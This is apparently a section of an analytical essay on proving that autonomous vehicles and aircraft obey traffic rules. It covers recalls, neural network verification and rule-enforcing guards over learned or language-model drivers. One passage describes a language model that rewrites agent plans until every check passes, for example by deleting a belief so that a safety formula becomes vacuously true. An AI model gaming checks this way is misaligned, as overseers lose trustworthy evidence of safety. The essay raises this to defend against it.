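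Germany has gone furthest towards requiring autonomous vehicles to obey traffic law. Its 2021 law requires them to be able to comply with the traffic rules by themselves. If a vehicle could continue only by breaking a rule, it must put itself into a safe state, normally by stopping. It can then propose a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who decides whether to allow it. For example, a car stuck behind a parked van could request permission to cross a solid line.

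This handles exceptions without making the program decide whether passing the van is "necessary". It is also easy to express as a property of a decision layer: whenever the agent believes that every way forward is unlawful, it eventually commands a stop. But no one can consult a supervisor in the half second before a collision. For emergencies, the law requires an accident avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority, much like the ranking of harms in Dennis and colleagues' aircraft agent. If harm to people is unavoidable, the system may not choose between them by personal characteristics such as age.

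### Who answers for a violation in the United States

American states write and enforce traffic law, while the federal government regulates vehicles. No federal standard requires an automated vehicle to obey traffic rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act if a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and repeated traffic violations may amount to such a defect.

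States differ on who is responsible for a violation. In Texas, the owner of the automated driving system counts as the operator when police or courts assess compliance with traffic law. In Arizona, police may cite the operator of the autonomous vehicle, as Alves and colleagues note.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to name on it. Since 1 July 2026, officers in the state have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must forward it to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The notice carries no fine, but it gives the department a record of violations to use when deciding whether to investigate the company or restrict its permit.

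California also requires manufacturers to certify in advance that they have designed the vehicle to comply with traffic law, except where departing from it is necessary to make people safer. The regulator, not the programmer, created this exception, but the manufacturer still has to decide what "necessary" means.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, needs a human to supervise it, so the human remains legally responsible for the driving. NHTSA has still treated some of the software's traffic violations as safety defects.

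In October 2020 Tesla introduced a feature that let cars pass all-way stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. According to the recall report that Tesla filed in January 2022, the car did this only if the user had enabled the feature, it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists, it had a clear enough view, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. These conditions resemble the guard of a plan in a BDI agent. Given a formula that required a full stop, AJPF would have found the violation in any agent with such a plan, but Tesla already knew about the behaviour because it had chosen it.

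After two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the feature with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature. NHTSA would have had little reason to object under a standard based only on harm.

Disabling a setting is easy to verify, but it removed only one cause of the violations. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles because the software might, among other things, fail to stop completely at stop signs or drive straight on from a turn-only lane. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million vehicles, after 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. Several incidents had occurred at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. Tesla had already taken action there, but this did not establish that its cars would behave correctly at other junctions.

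### Waymo and the stopped school buses

A driver in Texas who meets a school bus with its warning signals flashing must stop before reaching it. The driver may not go on until the bus moves off, its driver waves the car past, or the signals stop. (Traffic on the other side of a divided road is exempt.) In the notation used for the Highway Code, the rule is roughly:

□(meetBus ⇒ (released R ¬pass))

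Here "meetBus" is true at the moment the car reaches such a bus, and "released" becomes true when any of the three permissions arrives. A weaker formula, □(meetBus ⇒ ◇stop), would miss the violation that started the federal investigation. In September 2025 a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta, where the law is similar, stopped beside a school bus and then drove round it while children were getting off. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway and that neither the lights nor the stop sign was visible from the car's position. If so, the decision layer may have acted correctly on a false belief.

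NHTSA learned of the incident from a video in the media and opened an investigation in October. Because Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that similar violations had probably happened before. Similar violations had happened in Austin, Texas, where the school district's bus cameras recorded 19 by Waymo vehicles between the start of the school year and 20 November. Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but these violations caused no crash, so those reports would not have revealed them.

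Waymo updated its software and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported that all of them had received the new software by 17 November. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, but the company declined. More violations followed, and by January 2026 the district had counted over 20. By then the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate vehicles, had opened its own inquiry.

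The recall therefore formally completed the remedy without showing that it worked. To judge whether it worked, the regulator would need the number of encounters with buses as well as the number of violations, because a fall from five violations a month to two might only mean that the cars had met fewer buses. To be 95% confident that fewer than one encounter in 10,000 ended in a violation, it would need about 30,000 encounters in a row without a violation. Waymo could stage some of these on a closed track and simulate many more, but the result would then depend on how well the simulator reproduced awkward views of a bus.

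Waymo's overall safety record was good at the time. The Department for Transport cites peer-reviewed research by the company, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. But a fleet can prevent many ordinary crashes while repeatedly breaking one rule that protects children, so average harm is a poor measure of compliance with rules that matter only occasionally.

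### Why regulators ask for safety cases

European and British regulators mainly ask for a safety case supported by tests before deployment, and for data from the road afterwards. American regulators rely more on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, and investigate when something goes wrong. None of these regulators requires a formal proof that a vehicle complies with traffic law, though manufacturers may offer one.

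Regulators have practical reasons for this. They want one set of requirements for every design, and many designs have no small handwritten program to check. Regulators also have no official formulas to check such a program against. The British commissions thought it impossible to write precise rules for everything, but Regulation 157 shows that regulators can write some when the setting is simple enough. Crash statistics can't replace tests before approval, because a new vehicle hasn't driven far enough to produce them.

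In the school bus case, a manufacturer could claim that its cars never pass a stopped bus unlawfully, and split this into claims about recognising the bus and its signals, deciding to wait, and holding the car still. Model checking could support the claim about deciding to wait by covering every order in which lights, children and bus drivers' signals might appear. The manufacturer would still need cameras that recognise a bus from a driveway, and a regulator would still want to know how often they fail.

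## What carries over to learned decision-makers

In the agent studies, people wrote every plan by hand. Many newer vehicles use a learned decision-maker instead, such as a neural network trained on recorded driving, or a language model. Its behaviour comes from thousands to billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no single number corresponds to the rule that aircraft meeting head-on must turn right. How much anyone can prove about such a vehicle depends largely on where engineers put the learned part.

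### Four conditions behind the agent proofs

The proofs about Gwendolen agents relied on four conditions:

1. Every decision that the rule covers passes through the program.
2. The program's inputs form a short list of beliefs, so a model checker can try every combination.
3. The program is small enough to search.
4. The program doesn't change after the check.

Even the agent studies didn't always meet the first condition. VEC123's agent decided to avoid an intruder, but the Planner chose the route, so the proof didn't show that the aircraft would turn right.

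The table applies the conditions to four designs. In each row, the conditions concern the part that a proof would be about.

| Design | Part to prove things about | All decisions pass through it? | Short list of inputs? | Small enough? | Unchanged? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned perception, handwritten decisions | the agent | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One network from sensor to steering | the network | yes | no | rarely | until the next retraining |
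| Language model proposes, rule checker decides | the checker | if nothing bypasses it | if proposals come from a fixed list | yes | yes, even if the language model changes |
| Language model writes the agent's plans | the finished agent | yes | yes | if the plans are few | only if the writing stops before the check |

None of the conditions requires a person to have written the program. A small network with five numerical inputs may meet them better than a large handwritten program.

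### Learned perception under a handwritten agent

If a neural network detects other aircraft in camera images and alerts a BDI agent when one is approaching head-on, the proof from 2011 needs no change, because AJPF's environment model already supplies or withholds that alert at random. The proof shows that the agent handles the alert correctly. The alert's accuracy remains an assumption, as it was with a conventional sensor.

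Proofs about the camera network cover very little. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between programs that try to prove properties of neural networks. One set of problems uses three networks that recognise traffic signs, with three chosen photographs for each. The programs had to determine whether a network's answer could change if every pixel changed by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units. Proofs would show that such changes to those nine photographs don't alter the networks' answers, but they wouldn't cover any other photograph.

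For other photographs, the only evidence is measured accuracy, which depends on where the photographs come from. The most accurate of the three networks recognised 96.45% of German signs, 88.17% of Belgian signs and 81.50% of Chinese signs. If it misread stop signs as often as German signs in general, a car proven to stop at every stop sign it recognises would still miss about one in 28. The researchers designed these networks for computers with little power, so a commercial car should do better, but its manufacturer would still have to measure how much better.

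Retraining the camera network can also change what an agent's belief means. If the old version reported aircraft from 20,000 feet away and the new one reports them only from 5,000 feet, the agent still passes every check but turns too late.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It chooses among five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. Its developers stored the advisories in a table of more than two gigabytes. Because that might be too much for certified aircraft computers, researchers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes.

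Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network returns a score for each piece of advice, and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score. Each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation has its own network.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of these networks directly. Each network contains 300 units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If a solver knows which units are passing numbers on, the rest of the network is a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 units with two states each give 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoids trying them all:

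1. It writes the network as linear equations and adds the opposite of the property, so that any solution is a counterexample.
2. It looks for numbers that satisfy the equations, temporarily allowing some ReLUs to have the wrong output.
3. It corrects the wrong ReLUs one at a time.
4. If it has had to correct the same ReLU five times, it considers that unit's two states separately.
5. It stops when every ReLU is right, which gives a counterexample, or when every case has led to a contradiction, which proves the property.

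Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | held for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
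| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | held | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | held | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | held | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | held | 50 hours |
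| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | failed | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder near, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | held | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, after "strong left": "clear" | 1 | held | 5.5 hours |

The failure of property 8 revealed a real disagreement with the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. The researchers accepted the 35 failures of property 2 because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. Like the rewritten head-on formula for the 2011 agent, that decision needs support from somebody who didn't build the system.

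### What these proofs say about the head-on rule

Property 3 is the closest to the head-on rule, but any turn satisfies it, including a left turn. It also applies only when the aircraft are between 1,500 and 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so at the same height they would meet in less than a second. Even an immediate strong turn would move the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time.

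Reluplex could check a property that requires a right turn, since property 5 already has that form. But the networks might well fail it, because the developers optimised ACAS X to prevent collisions with few unnecessary alerts rather than to follow the Rules of the Air. Property 9 requires a strong left turn when the intruder is 8 to 23 degrees to the right of the aircraft's nose and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. If a pilot would call that encounter "approximately" head-on, the proof that the network satisfies property 9 also shows that it breaks the rule.

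A proof of this kind covers every combination of inputs within its limits, which testing can't do. Earlier work on certifying the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the input range in property 7, so 1.5 million tests spread evenly over that range would probably miss it completely. But a proof of property 3 applies only to that small part of the range. Reluplex couldn't prove or disprove property 7, which covers the whole range for one network.

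### Larger networks and camera images

The 2026 contest turned the same ten properties into 186 questions and allowed 116 seconds for each. In 2017, property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours per network. In the contest's main track, the winning program answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions, but that total doesn't show how many answers were about the largest networks.

The largest network in the contest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network has. The 18 problems about it involve determining whether changing some of the pixels in a particular image can change the network's answer. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. One set of problems uses two transformers, deliberately kept shallow and narrow, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, while a language model typically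 has billions.

The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner, 94 from the program in fourth place, and 955 from a buggy early prototype. Manufacturers would therefore have to qualify such a tool, as they would AJPF. The organisers want to eventually require that every claim that a property holds come with a proof that a separate program can check.

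A network that steers directly from camera images is hard to verify both because of its size and because nobody can write a formula for all the pixel grids that show an aircraft approaching head-on. One solution is to start from a real photograph of such an approach and prove that the network steers to the right for that photograph and every slightly altered version of it.

Another approach is to put a second network in front of the first. One set of contest problems concerns a controller that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A generator network produces each image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the line, its angle to the line, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The combined network takes these four numbers as input instead of thousands of pixels, so a tool can search their whole range.

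For the head-on rule, the generator would draw an approaching aircraft from its distance and direction and a few numbers for light and weather. The theorem would be that the network steers right for every image the generator can draw within set limits on those inputs. The generator is then the environment model, so if it never draws an aircraft in front of a low sun, the theorem doesn't cover that case.

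Even that theorem would cover only a single decision. To show that the aircraft stays clear of the intruder, engineers have to analyse the network together with the aircraft's motion. Some of the contest's tools can do this, including CORA, which can analyse a network that controls a car while it keeps a safe distance.

### A Highway Code adviser for any driver

Another approach is to leave the learned driver alone and give it a separate source of legal advice. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher describe going through all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand. They left out rules that don't concern autonomous cars, such as the one against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility, and wrote 313 Prolog rules for the others. Here is one for fog:

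`rule(r226a, standard, [visibilitySeriouslyReduced], [], [must-headlights_on, should-fog_lights_on]).`

The rule starts with its name, followed by the context (standard driving or an emergency), the beliefs the car must have, its intentions (none here), and the resulting actions. A car sends the adviser its context, beliefs and intentions, and gets back the actions from every matching rule. The only timed query took about a thousandth of a second. The labels preserve the difference between MUST and "should", which LTL formulas lose.

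An aviation version could have a rule that pairs the belief headOnDanger with the action must-turn_right. Collenette and colleagues suggest using AJPF to prove that an agent never ignores a "must". They argue that if the rules are encoded correctly, the vehicle is guaranteed to follow them. This guarantee holds only if the vehicle's beliefs are also correct, which they assume elsewhere in the paper.

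Missing beliefs are particularly harmful because of how the adviser matches rules. A rule applies only if the car reports every belief on the rule's list, so reporting more beliefs can add duties but never remove them. A car with worse perception may therefore have fewer duties. For example, a car that reports nothing about visibility has no duty to turn on its headlights.

The researchers tested the adviser with simulated cars at a traffic light, behind a slow vehicle and at a right turn. One car followed all the advice and drove well. Another, which they called "morally bankrupt", followed only the "must" actions. It obeyed the traffic light, but it stayed in the overtaking lane and turned right in front of oncoming traffic. The researchers describe its driving as strictly legal but say they would fail the car in a driving test.

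That description is doubtful. In their fog-light example, the adviser's reply also includes duties to drive with care and attention, show consideration for others and not drive dangerously. A car that cuts across oncoming traffic breaches all three. The simulated car had no way to carry out an instruction like "show consideration". A proof that an agent never ignores a "must" would therefore work for fog lights, but not for the duties that matter most in a difficult turn.

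The adviser also doesn't check whether its actions conflict, and it leaves the final choice to the car. It could advise a neural network as easily as a BDI agent, as long as the network can describe its situation in the adviser's vocabulary. A network that turns pixels directly into steering doesn't produce such a description.

### Blocking a command or replacing it

Unlike an adviser, a guard can overrule the driver. The guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) sits between a trained driving model and the vehicle's controls. Each of its rules limits the throttle, brake or steering. If the model's command is outside the limits, the guard replaces it with the nearest command inside them. The model needs no retraining.

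The same arrangement could apply the head-on rule to an aircraft that a language model flies. Suppose the model chooses from five proposals: hold course, turn left, turn right, climb or descend. AJPF could treat the proposals like sensor alerts and try every one in each round. With one yes/no belief about head-on danger, that makes only ten combinations per round, however large the language model is. The proof would still hold if the model were replaced, because it allows for any of the five proposals at any time.

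A guard that replaces commands can guarantee more than one that only blocks them. If the guard only blocks left turns and the model keeps proposing them, the aircraft flies straight on towards the intruder, although the rule requires a right turn. The guard therefore needs to command the right turn itself when the model proposes anything else or is too slow to respond.

With such a guard, engineers could prove that whenever the guard classifies a situation as a head-on danger, the next command is a right turn. They would also have to show that no command can reach the controls without passing the guard, and that the guard's rules never contradict one another. If one rule requires steering right and another forbids it, no command satisfies both.

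The guard also depends on true beliefs about the scene. The 2026 guard works with any driving model that "exposes its scene signals", so it relies on the model's detection of what is around the car. If the model misses a pedestrian, the guard does too and lets the command through. A separate sensor for the guard would remove that weakness but add cost.

*SanDRA* (2025) tested a stricter check on a language model that drives on a simulated motorway. Before the car acts on a decision, the system calculates which positions the car could reach and where other vehicles might be, and it can also take formal traffic rules into account. The car kept a safe distance much more consistently than one driven by DiLu, an earlier language-model system, and it never broke the speed limit. Including the traffic rules helped most, but it also caused more emergency braking, so the car covered less distance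 in dense traffic. Assuming that other vehicles might do anything physically possible left larger gaps but often made the car brake unnecessarily.

### Training the driver on the rules

Developers can also try to teach the rules to the driving model itself. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) trained a model that turns camera images into driving actions, first on demonstrations by an expert driver and then with rewards for obeying formal versions of rules in the Highway Code.

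After training on the demonstrations alone, the model obeyed the safe-speed rule in every test in clear weather and on wet roads. On icy roads it obeyed the rule in 43.6% of cases, partly because the expert hadn't always obeyed it either. The extra training raised this to 100%. Compliance with the following-distance rule improved much less. It started between 75% and 87%, depending on the situation, and rose by about two to four percentage points, so even in the best situation the model still broke the rule in roughly one case in ten.

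*TrafficSignBench* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 34 kinds of traffic sign. Standard planners had success rates between 2.9% and 9.0%, where success apparently requires the car to obey the sign and reach its destination. One of them, PlanT-2, improved from 5.9% to 72.3% after training on expert demonstrations. It then broke the rule in 3.4% of runs, and most of its remaining failures came from going the wrong way.

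*Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, describes a system that retrieves the relevant traffic rules during driving and passes them to a language model. The model separates legal duties from advice and assesses each possible action. It may handle vaguely worded rules better than Prolog can, but its assessment is still the output of a learned system.

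If developers trained an aircraft's controller on the head-on rule in one of these ways, they could report how often it turned right in tests, but they couldn't prove that it always would. Similarly, a score of 100% on icy roads is a very good result, but it applies only to the roads tested.

### Plans written by a language model

A language model could instead write the plans of a BDI agent before the aircraft flies. It would then take the place of a human programmer, and AJPF could check the finished agent as usual. If the model wrote a plan that turned left to get back on course during a head-on encounter, like the mistake that Webster and colleagues planted in 2011, AJPF would produce a counterexample, which the developers could give to the model with a request for a correction.

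A language model that keeps rewriting the plans until every check passes may produce plans that pass but are unsafe. For example, deleting the plan that adds the belief objectIsApproaching would make the 2011 head-on formula vacuously true, and the agent would ignore every intruder. A person should therefore check that the conditions in the formulas can arise. A person should also write the formulas, because if the same model wrote both the plans and the formulas, both could contain the same mistake about the rule.

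*Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) tried something similar with eight language models, which had to revise the operating rules of a lane-following autopilot within a fixed grammar. The researchers measured whether each revised rule followed the grammar and was still grounded in the existing rules and the conditions the system was meant for. Software can check the grammar, but the study relied on experts to rate the models' explanations, which had to identify what was inconsistent in the old rule and justify each major change.

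Letting the model write plans during the flight is much harder to justify, because the agent then changes after it has been checked. There may not be time to check it again. An intruder 20,000 feet away arrives in about 37 seconds, and AJPF took longer than that to check a single property of the 2011 aircraft agent. It would be safer to let the model add plans for unusual situations but keep the head-on rule in a fixed guard that the new plans can't override.

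### A proof, a statistical bound and a test result

The evidence for these designs is of three kinds, and a regulator should treat each differently.

| Kind of evidence | Example for the head-on rule | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof | Within stated limits of distance, direction and speed, the network always advises a right turn | encounters outside the limits, and wrong sensor readings |
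| Statistical bound | 1.5 million random encounters contain no wrong turn, so with 95% confidence fewer than one in 500,000 goes wrong | rare situations, and airspace unlike the sample |
| Test result | The aircraft turned right in 40 encounters that engineers chose | every other encounter |

A statistical bound requires a random sample from the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, but many tests deliberately don't use one. *ROMAN* (2026) describes a program that searches for traffic situations in which driving software breaks the law. The program found more violations than two earlier tools. Each violation proves that the software can break that law. But because the program searches for violations, their share among the situations it tested doesn't estimate how often the software breaks the law on ordinary roads.

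Verification programs can report the same result on different kinds of evidence. In the neural network verification contest, a program scores ten points for correctly reporting that a property holds, whatever method it used. Most of the programs try to prove the property. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation, a method its developer calls unsound. NNV can use a method that handles larger networks but gives only a probability. A regulator told that a property holds would therefore need to ask which method produced the result.

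### Should certification require a readable decision layer?

The two papers on certification by Fisher and colleagues provide most of an argument for requiring manufacturers to put decisions in a program that people can read and check:

1. A regulator needs to know that a vehicle will make the right decisions for good reasons.
2. Tests can't establish this, because there are too many possible situations.
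3. Formal verification can, if the decisions and reasons are explicit in a program.
4. Engineers can put the important decisions in such a program without making the vehicle worse.

The need to know why a vehicle acted is clearest after something has gone wrong. Fisher and colleagues say in their 2020 framework that certification sometimes has to consider why software acted as well as what it did. Sartor and colleagues argue from fairness that if human drivers and autonomous vehicles share the road, people should be able to question both on the same grounds. But the current British and United Nations standards mainly concern how the vehicle drives, and a vehicle can drive well without a readable reason for each choice.

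Testing has limits, as the ACAS Xu figures show, but verification doesn't always need a readable program. Katz and colleagues proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which contain no beliefs, goals or plans. Their method establishes what a network will do, but not why.

The weakest claim is that engineers can move the important decisions into a readable program. A program can easily contain the rule "enter only if there is a safe gap", but deciding whether a gap is safe may take a trained network. The strongest objection to the argument is therefore that the part that follows rules may be provable while most of the risk lies in the learned part. *TrafficSignBench* gives some support for this objection. When the researchers stopped telling the trained planner which sign it was facing, its score fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, a loss that no proof about its decisions would have made up for.

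In the icy-road case, by contrast, the model drove too fast because it had learned from an expert who did. A handwritten speed rule would have corrected this, provided the car had detected the ice. So the learned part can also be wrong about what to do, and a readable layer helps correct such errors.

If a proven guard turns the aircraft right whenever it believes there is a head-on danger, the aircraft can break the rule only if that belief is missing or the controls fail. Suppose sensor errors cause the belief to be missing in 10 encounters in 100,000, and the controls fail in 1 in 100,000. The aircraft then breaks the rule in at most 11 encounters in 100,000. The proof rules out bad decisions, but sensor errors still account for 10 of those 11.

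The proof also reduces testing less than one might hope. Showing that the sensor misses fewer than one intruder in 10,000 takes as many encounters as showing that a whole aircraft with no readable decision layer goes wrong that rarely. But a separate decision layer lets engineers test the sensor on recordings and reuse the results when they change the agent or add a rule, instead of flying or simulating the encounters again after every change.

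This supports requiring something narrower than a fully readable decision layer. For each rule with clear conditions, such as the head-on rule or a stop sign, a regulator could ask the manufacturer to identify the component that enforces it, prove that the component does so whatever the learned part proposes, and measure how often the component's inputs are wrong. A learned driver with a guard could meet that requirement. For duties such as driving with consideration, nobody yet has a formula to prove, so the regulator would have to judge the driving itself.
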